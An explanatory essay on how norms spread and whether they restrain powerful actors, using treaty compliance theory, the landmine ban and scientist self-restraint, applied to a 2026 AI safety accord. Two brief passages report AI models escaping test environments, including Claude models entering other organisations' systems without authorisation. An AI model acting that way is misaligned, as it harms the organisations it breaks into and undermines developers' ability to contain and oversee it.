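# Shared Global Norms for Responsible Technology Use: How They Form and Whether They Constrain Powerful Developers

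## What is a shared norm, and how does it differ from a law or a promise?

On 29 September 2026, leaders of six competing technology companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a promise to control the risks of their most capable AI models and to let outside auditors check those controls. A company that breaks the promise faces no penalty, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) pointed out. President Donald Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

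Agreements like this are older than AI. Governments, scientists and companies have tried to settle what counts as responsible use of nuclear energy, toxic chemicals, microbes, computer networks and gene editing, sometimes by law but often without it. In each case they were trying to establish a norm, which is a shared expectation about how a certain kind of actor ought to behave, backed by approval and disapproval. People have long disagreed about whether norms restrain the actors who would gain most by ignoring them, and much of the disagreement arises because they measure different things.

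### Norms and their neighbours

Scholars usually define a norm as a "collective expectation" about how actors who share an identity should behave. *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (Finnemore, 2017) argues that because the expectation must be collective, nobody can create a norm by announcing one. The United States spent years telling other countries that it was wrong to hack foreign companies for commercial gain, but in Finnemore's view a norm began to take shape only when China, the United Kingdom and other members of the G20 group of large economies signed on. Finnemore also argues that people conform out of identity, because they belong to a group or want to, even when they dislike the rule. Most people would not choose to wear a necktie, but they put one on when the occasion demands it.

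A norm also has to specify who should do what. "AI should benefit everyone" is a principle, and almost anyone can sign it because it requires nothing of anyone in particular. "A company that builds a highly capable AI model should have outsiders test it before release" would be a norm if enough of the relevant people believed it. Finnemore notes that negotiators often prefer principles because vague text leaves room to fudge.

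Norms exist in people's expectations, but most of the things newspapers call norms are documents. These documents differ in who makes them, whom they address and what happens when someone breaches them.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it addresses | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | No single author; it exists once a group shares the expectation | Everyone in a given role | Disapproval, loss of standing |
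| Voluntary commitment | The company or state that gives the promise, often at a government's urging | The one who promises | Embarrassment; no court can enforce it |
| Code of conduct | A profession, an industry or a group of states | Its own members | Whatever the group provides for, from nothing to expulsion |
| Soft law | States or international organisations, in a text they choose not to make legally binding | Mostly states, sometimes companies | Criticism and diplomatic pressure |
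| Technical standard | A standards body, usually with engineers and firms on its committees | Anyone who makes or runs the product | Lost customers or certification; a legal penalty only where a law or contract demands the standard |
| Treaty | States | The states that join | A violation of international law, to which other parties may respond with protest, retaliation or sometimes a lawsuit |
| Domestic law | A legislature | Everyone under its jurisdiction | Fines, damages, prison |

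The rows overlap in practice. The cybersecurity framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is a voluntary standard, but Finnemore describes it as containing many norms, and many firms adopted it partly to show suppliers and governments that they were trustworthy. The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that its backers hope will become something more. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that it "sets forth expectations" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). That is close to the textbook definition of a norm, though it doesn't establish whether anyone beyond the participants shares those expectations.

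Whether a rule is law doesn't settle whether it is a shared norm. Many people share copyrighted files without feeling that they have done anything wrong, so the law there has no norm to support it. Finnemore uses Saudi Arabia's membership of the UN convention against discrimination towards women to show that states can sign a binding text, attach reservations to it and carry on as before. Norms can also exist without laws. Programmers hold strong views about what makes good software, and hardly any of those views have legal force.

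People settle for a norm mostly because a law or treaty is often unavailable. Treaties take years and need Senate approval in the United States, and governments worry about locking in a rule that the next version of the technology will make outdated. Firms and campaigners can promote a norm as well as states can. However, courts can't enforce a norm unless a government later writes it into law.

### Who the powerful developers are

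The actors that matter most here are states with weapons programmes and firms that lead a technology. They have little in common as organisations, but both are few in number, know more about their own work than anyone who might check it, and are hard to punish. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes observed that sanctions tend to work against economically vulnerable and politically weak countries, and that only major powers can impose them alone. A norm aimed at a major power therefore has less enforcement behind it than a norm aimed at anyone else.

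For AI, the leading firms are the frontier developers, which build the most capable models of their time, called frontier models. Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's permission, so a developer that publishes them cannot take them back. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can decide who gets access. Anthropic did this with its model Mythos, which Fortune (2026) reported was available as of June 2026 only to selected partners, such as banks and large technology companies.

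Safety testing before release checks a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and for unwanted behaviour, such as breaking into computer systems that nobody told it to enter. The Accord covers both, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The tests themselves can go wrong. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation.

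A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The developer promises to apply the relevant safeguards before going further if tests show that a model has a given capability. The developer writes the framework and can rewrite it, so it is a voluntary commitment unless a law requires it. People also use the phrase more loosely. Chris Lehane of OpenAI, for example, seems to have meant public rules when he said in June 2026 that democratic institutions should develop "effective safety frameworks".

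### Why compliance is not effect

An actor complies with a norm when its behaviour matches the norm, whatever the reason. The norm's effect is the difference between what the actor does and what it would have done without the norm. A company that has always paid outsiders to test its products complies with a norm of outside testing from the day it signs, even though the norm has not changed its behaviour.

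Compliance is easier to see than whether an agreement changed what anyone did, so the two are easy to confuse. In December 2026 the Accord's signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). In January it should be simple to count which of them did, but the count won't show who would have hired one anyway. Some might have, because companies were already taking some of the Accord's steps in some form or had promised them earlier, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

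Political scientists had this argument about treaties in the 1990s. One group, including Chayes and Chayes, had found that states keep most of their international agreements with very little threat of punishment. They usually attributed failures to comply to ambiguous text, a government's lack of capacity, or economic and social changes beyond its control. They concluded that punishment was mostly irrelevant and that better procedures, technical help and openness would do more good.

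Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with their treaties, but argued that this gives little guidance about how they would treat a demanding one. States choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect everybody to break. Most existing treaties therefore ask for little more than the parties would have done anyway, so a high rate of compliance is to be expected.

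Their illustration is a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either place, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But she has not checked the programme. Orchestras with little time to practise may have switched to easier pieces, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

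In Downs and colleagues' account, the counterpart of musical difficulty is depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can directly observe what states would have done, so they suggest estimating it from the situation when the states signed or from the trend in the years before. They admit that both estimates are crude.

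Depth matters because it changes the temptation to cheat. Downs and colleagues work this through with two states that each charge a 100 percent tariff on the other's goods. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more, for a while, if it keeps its own tariff high and lets the other do the cutting. Only the threat that the other side will go back to high tariffs holds the deal together. If *G* is the one-time gain from cheating, *L* the loss in each period of punishment, *T* the number of periods it lasts, and *δ* the weight that a state gives to next period's results compared with this period's, the threat works when

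*G* ≤ *L* (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᵀ).

With *δ* at 0.95, the value they use, two periods of punishment deter cheating for any gain up to about 1.85 times *L*, and endless punishment deters it for gains up to 19 times *L*. In their model, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs only the two-period threat. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even endless punishment cannot sustain a cut deeper than 37.19 percent. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but agreements that require more of their members generally need more enforcement.

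Disapproval is often the only punishment for breaking a norm. If the argument also holds for norms, we should expect good compliance where a norm requires little and problems where it requires a lot. A perfect record of keeping an unenforced promise may therefore only show that the promise required little.

This does not prove that norms do nothing. Downs and colleagues accept that even a modest departure from business as usual may be quite valuable. Measuring depth from the day of signing can also miss a norm's earlier effects. Suppose that campaigners spend ten years persuading governments that a weapon is disgraceful, and the governments give it up before signing a treaty. Measured from the signing date, the treaty required no change, but the norm may already have had its full effect.

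### A worked example

High compliance with a code does not show that the code caused it. Suppose nine out of ten companies that signed a code on safety testing test properly, but so do eight out of ten comparable companies that never signed. Most of the signatories' good behaviour would evidently have happened anyway, and the code accounts for at most 10 percentage points of their 90 percent compliance rate.

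Signing may not have caused even those 10 points. Companies choose whether to sign, and the ones that do may have been different from the start, which would make the result a selection effect. Suppose that cautious companies always test properly, that half of hurried companies do, and that signing makes no difference to either group.

| | Cautious companies | Hurried companies | Companies that test properly |
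|---|---|---|---|
| 10 signatories | 8 | 2 | 8 + 1 = 9 |
| 10 non-signatories | 6 | 4 | 6 + 2 = 8 |

The totals are still nine against eight, and the code has had no effect on anybody. Cautious companies were more willing to sign because the promise didn't require them to change anything.

A plain comparison can also understate the good the code did. A company may sign because it has just had an embarrassing accident, in which case the signatories start out worse than the rest. This is plausible, since three of the Accord's six signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which their models got beyond a test environment, as Mascellino reports. A norm can also affect companies that never signed. If customers come to expect proper testing from everyone, the eight good non-signatories may behave well partly because of the code, and the "at most" holds only for the effect of signing.

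### Three tests

To claim that a norm had an effect, one must at least show that the actor's behaviour changed after adopting it. This test rules out promises to carry on as before. A change is weak evidence on its own, because behaviour also changes for other reasons, such as a new law, a cheaper method or a frightening accident. The starting date also needs care, because campaigners may have changed the actor's behaviour before anyone signed.

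A norm's effect can be estimated by comparing how much behavior changed among actors who adopted it with how much it changed among comparable actors who did not. If six of the ten signatories to a code tested properly before it and nine did afterwards, the rise is 30 percentage points. If non-signatories went from six to eight out of ten over the same years, 20 of those points would probably have come without the code. This comparison removes the effect of constant differences between the groups, but it does not rule out that the signatories were already improving faster. Often the main difficulty is finding actors to compare. Only nine states have nuclear weapons and only a handful of companies build frontier models, and with numbers that small, a single company changing its mind can create or erase the result.

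A norm is tested when someone would gain by breaking it. The argument of Downs and colleagues matters most here, since everyone will comply with a norm against something that nobody wants to do. A developer that delays a product for more testing gives up very little if its rivals are a year behind. The same delay a week before a rival's launch is much better evidence that the norm constrains the developer. Failure under pressure doesn't show that the norm had no effect, because it may still have made breaches rarer or more harmful to the violator. Compliance under pressure doesn't prove that the norm was the cause, either. A state that refrains from using a weapon against an enemy who can reply in kind may be respecting a norm, or it may just fear retaliation.

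## How does a norm spread from a few advocates to most states and firms?

The best-known account of how norms spread is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998). It divides the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation. A norm entrepreneur is a person or organisation that campaigns for others to adopt a new norm, and a norm cascade is the stage at which adoption speeds up because so many others have already adopted the norm. Most proposed norms probably never spread widely enough for anyone to test them. Finnemore thinks that failure may be the usual outcome, partly because the people who control an agenda can keep a new idea off it.

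| Stage | Who acts | Why | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs and the organisations they work through | Empathy, altruism, belief in the idea | Persuasion |
| Cascade | Early adopters, international organisations and campaign networks, which press the remaining states | The remaining states want legitimacy, a sense of belonging and esteem | Praise and criticism, sometimes backed by rewards or sanctions |
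| Internalisation | Professions and government departments | Habit; few people consider doing otherwise | Training and repetition |

### From campaign to habit

Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and afterwards campaigned for armies to spare the wounded and the people treating them. Commanders regarded captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war, so he had to persuade them that they could give these up and still win. Finnemore and Sikkink use the case to argue that a new norm always has to compete with an older one. That is also why campaigners sometimes deliberately defy accepted standards of behaviour. Suffragettes broke windows and went on hunger strike because they objected to those standards.

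Advocates persuade largely through how they describe a practice. Campaigners against female genital mutilation made little progress while they called it female circumcision, because many societies value male circumcision. They won more support after they renamed it and presented it as violence against women, which connected it to human rights norms that people already accepted.

Women's suffrage spread much faster in the cascade stage than during emergence. Twenty states adopted it between 1848, when American campaigners met at Seneca Falls, and 1930. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country had given women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards some did so with no domestic pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink's explanation is that governments want one another's approval, because leaders like to be well thought of and citizens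 judge a government partly by what other countries think of it. But those twenty years also included a world war and the founding of several new states, so imitation may not account for the whole increase.

By the last stage, hardly anyone discusses the norm. Few people now debate whether women should vote or whether soldiers may attack medics. This makes a norm hard to study when it is strongest, because people who never consider breaking a rule leave no record of having decided to keep it. While a norm is still contested, Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of it in the excuses people give for not following it. American officials spent years explaining why they needed landmines in Korea, which would have been unnecessary if they had not recognised a norm against mines.

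### The one-third rule

Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that a cascade rarely begins before about a third of all states have adopted a norm. The twenty states with women's suffrage in 1930 were roughly a third of all states at the time. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody had yet explained why norms tip or how to predict when one will.

It also matters which states make up the third. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. A country that neither makes nor uses landmines adds to the count when it renounces them, but doesn't reduce the number of mines. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela.

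A common criticism of the stage model is that it was built on successes. The article's main examples (the first Geneva Convention, women's suffrage and the landmine ban) all cascaded. This is a problem for the one-third rule, because any norm that most states adopt must at some point have been adopted by a third of them. The fact that successful norms passed this point is therefore very little evidence for the rule unless we also know how many norms reached a third and then stalled.

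Finnemore and Sikkink discuss one clear failure, the campaign against alcohol, which never reached a critical mass even though many of its supporters also campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage. They favour the explanation that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially if the chain from cause to harm is short, or when they require legal equality. This fits the cases, but scholars developed it after the outcomes were known. Scholars also disagree about it, because chemical weapons were singled out for prohibition although they are not obviously more terrible than other weapons.

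### The landmine ban

The norm against anti-personnel landmines moved from emergence into a cascade in about five years. Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and the United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines the same year. In October 1996 the Canadian government invited other governments to sign a ban in Ottawa at the end of 1997. Finnemore thinks it helped that campaigners and Canada led the effort, because nobody suspected them of seeking a geopolitical advantage. Opposition from the great powers may also have helped, by giving smaller states a chance to lead and be praised for it.

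By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban on landmines. Britain and France, which both produced mines, joined them in the middle of the year, and negotiators in Oslo agreed the text of a treaty on 18 September. It opened for signature in Ottawa on 3 December. Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states ratified it that month, but they confuse signing with ratifying, the later step by which a state binds itself. *Anti-Personnel Landmines*, from Cambodia's mine-clearance agency CMAC, reports that 122 governments signed in December. The treaty came into force in 1999.

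Members of the Ottawa Convention must destroy their stockpiles of anti-personnel mines within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can request more time for clearance, according to Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Convention*. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that the treaty had 166 members by 2025, and that 94 of them had finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. Of the 50 countries that once produced these mines, 34 are now members, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Universalization*. Behaviour changed after states joined, though some armies might have scrapped ageing mines anyway.

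The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Britain and France are the only permanent members of the UN Security Council that did. Landmine Monitor 2025 lists twelve countries that make anti-personnel mines or have not promised to stop, including Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since it invaded in February 2022.

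The United States never joined the mine ban treaty, but for two decades it behaved almost like a member. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) recounts that it used anti-personnel mines once, in Afghanistan in 2002, made no new ones, and paid for more mine clearance than any other country. The norm may have constrained it even outside the treaty, or American forces may have had little use for mines outside Korea and so gave up little by not using them. The record since 2024 somewhat supports the second explanation. In late 2024 the Biden administration agreed to send mines to Ukraine, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that would let American commanders use them anywhere in the world.

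### Why small differences can decide the outcome

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) worked out how a cascade can start, or fail to start, among people who simply watch one another. He gave each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. In his main example, a riot, 100 people are standing in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

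If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would be willing to be second, and the riot would end with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a reporter would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Granovetter argues that we can't work out what people believe from what a group does.

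The general rule is short. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share who have joined by time *t*. In the next period the share will be

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and it stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds vary, is 12.2, the formula gives about 6 rioters out of 100. If it is 12.3, practically everyone joins.

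Governments have thresholds too, and some announce theirs. When the landmine treaty opened for signature, Armenia said it supported the ban but would join only if other countries in its region made a similar commitment, and the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2025) still lists this as its position. Signatures from other continents do not meet that condition. If Armenia's neighbours reason the same way, none of them will join, even if all of them would prefer a region without mines.

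Unlike people in a crowd, governments can tell each other their thresholds and agree to move together. Treaties often use this by taking effect only after a set number of ratifications, 40 in the case of the landmine treaty. As in Granovetter's model, small differences in thresholds are therefore more likely to change the outcome greatly where actors can't communicate or don't believe one another.

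### Tipping a convention in the laboratory

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) deliberately caused tipping in an experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*. They divided 194 people among ten online groups, each with 20 to 30 members including the researchers' own helpers. In each round, members met in random pairs, saw the same picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched. Nobody could see what the whole group was doing, but each group soon settled on one name.

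The helpers then began to use a different name and never gave it up. They made up between about 15 and 35 percent of the members, depending on the group. Minorities below about 25 percent failed to change the convention, while those that reached 25 percent won over most of the others. In one case a single extra person made the difference. Centola and colleagues expected the critical share to vary with the setting. Their figure counts people who will never give way, whereas Finnemore and Sikkink's third of states may include many that joined casually, so the two thresholds measure different things.

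The experiment is good evidence that a committed minority can overturn a settled convention. It is much weaker evidence about weapons or frontier AI, because everyone in the experiment counted equally and nobody cared which name the group settled on. Participants only wanted to match each other, so each person who switched made switching more attractive to the rest. A state that gives up a weapon may make others less willing to follow, since a rival that keeps the weapon gains an advantage.

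If three countries or companies control most of a technology, most of the relevant behaviour can stay unchanged even if everybody else adopts a norm. Advocates can't start by building a minority of a quarter among the three, because that is less than one member. Each of the three is critical in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense and has to be won over individually. About four fifths of the world's states joined the landmine ban, but Russia, China and the United States did not.

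### Routes of spread

States and firms may adopt the same norm for different reasons, and the reason affects how long the norm will last. One that campaigners have persuaded should keep to it even when nobody is watching, while one that gave in to a threat has a reason to stop once the threat has gone.

Campaigners who want to change a powerful state mostly have to rely on persuasion, because they have nothing to threaten it with. Rewards and threats work better on weaker states. The World Bank and the UN, for example, can offer money and other help to poorer countries that accept their ideas. Powerful states can use more rewards and threats than anyone else and have more opportunities to persuade, which is one reason their norms tend to spread. A state can also use a threat to express a norm. Finnemore interprets the US indictment of five Chinese hackers in May 2014 as partly an attempt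 to stop people from assuming that governments are allowed to hack for commercial gain.

Norms can spread by imitation, without arguments or threats. Finnemore and Sikkink expect governments that feel insecure about their standing to copy others most eagerly. They cite research by Amy Gurowitz, who found Japan more open than Germany to international norms on refugees because Japan was less sure of its position as a political leader. Other researchers have argued that developing countries buy advanced weapons partly for status, so imitation can spread an arms build-up as easily as restraint.

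Professional training works more slowly, but it puts people who already hold a norm into the offices where they can apply it. Ecologists who wanted to clean up the Mediterranean persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with other ecologists. Training can also block a norm. Economists at the World Bank resisted norms about fighting poverty and meeting basic needs because they couldn't quantify many of the costs and benefits.

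Norms can also enter domestic law without a treaty, as AI ethics did in Europe. From about 2015, engineers' associations, researchers, campaigners and companies published lists of principles for AI, many of which mentioned bias, transparency and safety. The European Commission asked a group of experts for guidelines, which appeared in 2019. In April 2021 it proposed a regulation that would place duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. Several of these duties, such as checking training data for bias and giving users enough information to interpret a system's output, covered the same concerns as the lists. International organisations were still discussing general principles at the time.

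The Commission's own process, which went from expert guidelines to a policy paper to a bill, makes a connection between the lists and the law likely. Similar wording doesn't prove that the lists caused the law, since legislators could have worried about biased data without them. The proposal also required a risk management system, which none of the lists had called for. Some of the lists' vagueness remained in the proposal, which largely left providers to judge which risks were acceptable.

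### Timing

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in regulating new technology. While a technology is young, changing its course is easy, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Campaigners who wait until they can point to victims therefore face opponents with a great deal to lose.

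The landmine campaign started very late by this standard. Armies had already used mines for decades, and campaigners could show photographs of people maimed by them. The campaign succeeded anyway, perhaps because few of the armies that gave up mines depended on them. Waiting is riskier with a technology that nobody can withdraw, such as an AI model whose weights are already public.

Many people conclude that agreement has to wait for a disaster, which is plausible but not well established. Finnemore and Sikkink note that wars and depressions send people looking for new ideas and discredit those of the losing side. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI, suggesting that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. The evidence has the same weakness as the evidence for the stage model, because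 historians write about the disasters that led to agreements and have less reason to list the ones that led to nothing. The landmine ban also came about without a single dramatic crisis, after mines had injured people steadily for years. And a crisis can push governments away from agreement, as the landmine treaty's recent history shows.

### How norms weaken

Finnemore and Sikkink's diagram of the norm life cycle runs in one direction, but later writers treat the process as less orderly. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) describes it as non-linear and lists several ways states avoid following a norm without rejecting it. A government may adopt the norm for its reputation without changing its behaviour. It may also interpret the norm so broadly that its own behaviour fits, or break the norm and insist that it still honours the values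 behind it.

Ukraine tried reinterpretation in July 2025, when it announced that it was suspending the landmine treaty during its war with Russia. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and it does not let a country leave in the middle of an armed conflict. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that the other members rejected the move that December and confirmed that the obligations apply in wartime. This protected the rule's meaning but gave them no way to make Ukraine follow it. American policy reinterprets the rule differently, treating "non-persistent" mines, which stop working after a set time, as more acceptable than others, although the treaty bans both.

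Openly violating a norm weakens it more if the violator faces no consequences. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argue in *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012) that violations can cascade much as adoption does. One actor breaks the norm, and others see that nobody punishes the violation and begin to break the norm too.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland legally withdrew from the landmine treaty. Ministers from Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving in March 2025, Finland's prime minister did the same in April, and all five states had given formal notice by 20 August. The Baltic states completed their withdrawal in December, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also planned to start making mines again.

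This could be a small cascade in reverse, with each departure making the next one easier. But all five countries border Russia and cited its invasion of Ukraine, so they may just have responded to the same threat. Either way, they were long-standing members that left when they thought they might need mines, so their membership in safer years had been poor evidence of what they would do under pressure.

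The remaining members expressed "regret", which New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, considered too weak. In UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), a speaker at the launch of the 2025 Landmine Monitor accepted that the withdrawals were legal but called them a retreat from the treaty's norms. The norm has not collapsed, since Lebanon joined in 2026 and the treaty still had 162 members that November, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by the mine-clearance charity MAG. But mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of that toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines. Many of the casualties were in countries that never joined, such as Myanmar, or were caused by improvised mines laid by armed groups, so the total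 is a poor measure of members' compliance.

Norms also have organised opponents. *Norm Antipreneurs and Theorising Resistance to Normative Change* (Bloomfield, 2016) calls those who defend the status quo against a new norm "antipreneurs". They usually have the easier job, because a norm entrepreneur has to persuade many governments to change what they do, while an antipreneur may only need to delay a decision. In a body that works by consensus, one determined government can do that alone. The landmine campaigners avoided this problem by negotiating with the governments that were willing to sign. This produced a strong treaty quickly but left the most powerful opponents outside it.

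## When have scientists restrained their own field?

The landmine campaigners asked armies to give something up, whereas scientists have sometimes proposed limits on their own work. This kind of restraint ought to be easier, because the people making the promise are the ones who have to keep it. Scientists also tend to learn what a new technique can do before anyone has built an industry on it. Some of their attempts produced a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a line of work, while others only called for one.

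| Case | Who asked | What stopped | For how long | Who broke ranks | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, 1939 | Leo Szilard and a few other refugee physicists | Publication by one American group | About three weeks | Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris never joined | Government research in Britain and Germany |
| Nuclear fission, 1940 | Gregory Breit and other physicists in the United States | Publication of sensitive results | Until official wartime secrecy took over | No known breach | The American bomb project |
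| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Eleven biologists led by Paul Berg | Two kinds of experiment | About seven months | No known breach | Graded safety rules, later relaxed |
| Bird flu, 2012 | 39 flu researchers | Experiments to make the virus spread more easily | One year | No known breach | An American funding pause, 2014–17 |
| Heritable gene editing, 2015 | Organisers of an international summit | Pregnancies from edited embryos | No end date | He Jiankui, 2018 | Prison for He; start-ups from 2025 |
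| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | 38 scientists | Attempts to build them | No end date | No known breach | Recommendations and meetings |
| Frontier AI, 2023 | The Future of Life Institute and over 30,000 signatories | Nothing | – | No leading developer joined | Stronger models |
| Mathematics by AI, 2026 | Leading mathematicians | Nothing | – | OpenAI carried on | 722 manuscripts |

### Physicists and the chain reaction

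In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium atom splits when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction could follow, and possibly a bomb. Szilard, a Hungarian living in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share such results privately instead of publishing them. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed these events from letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" But in March he agreed to go along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers.

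Szilard had written to Joliot in February to warn him that a request for secrecy might follow. Weeks passed without one, and Joliot's team published its evidence that fission releases neutrons. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Journals would record the date each paper arrived, to protect its authors' claim to the discovery, but delay printing it. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

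Joliot replied that he would publish. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If other people published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken press report had also led them to think that an American group had already announced their discovery. Weart suggests that they would have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

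The Columbia group gave up on secrecy and published too. On 22 April the French group published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries started official research.

A year later the same idea worked. In the spring of 1940 Columbia withheld Fermi's measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs, although Fermi thought the secrecy absurd. The measurement showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work in a reactor, which needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. In June two Berkeley physicists published a step toward plutonium without realizing that their work was connected with fission, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send fission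 papers to his committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published about fission, without government involvement. Germany was defeating France at the time, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

German physicists measured carbon later that year and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Weart says only that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That caution seems right, because historians of the German project, such as Mark Walker, have found that officials also considered very pure graphite too expensive, so the correct number might not have changed their plans. Withholding papers could also reveal the secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov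 noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

These physicists withheld information but continued the research, and several of them later helped build the bomb. The episode is good evidence that a field can keep secrets from an enemy, but much weaker evidence that it can give up a line of work.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

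In 1974, biologists stopped some of their work on joining DNA from different organisms and copying it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He had already shelved the experiment in 1971, after a colleague, Robert Pollack, asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

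In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not naturally have, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked for an international meeting and for a committee at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology.

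The moratorium ended in February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They replaced it with safety precautions that increased with the estimated risk of the experiment, and put off only the most dangerous work. The physical precautions ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms with lower air pressure than the corridor. As a biological precaution, researchers would have to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH turned the scheme into guidelines in June 1976. For one grade of weakened bacteria, the guidelines allowed the DNA to survive outside the laboratory in no more than one cell in 100 million.

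Laboratories that ignored the guidelines risked losing their grants. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The guidelines did not bind private companies, but the main ones said they would comply.

Later experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared. NIH researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and found that it infected mice far less easily than the virus itself did. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments needed little special containment. The new evidence justified much of this relaxation, but it also suited researchers and the biotechnology companies founded since 1976.

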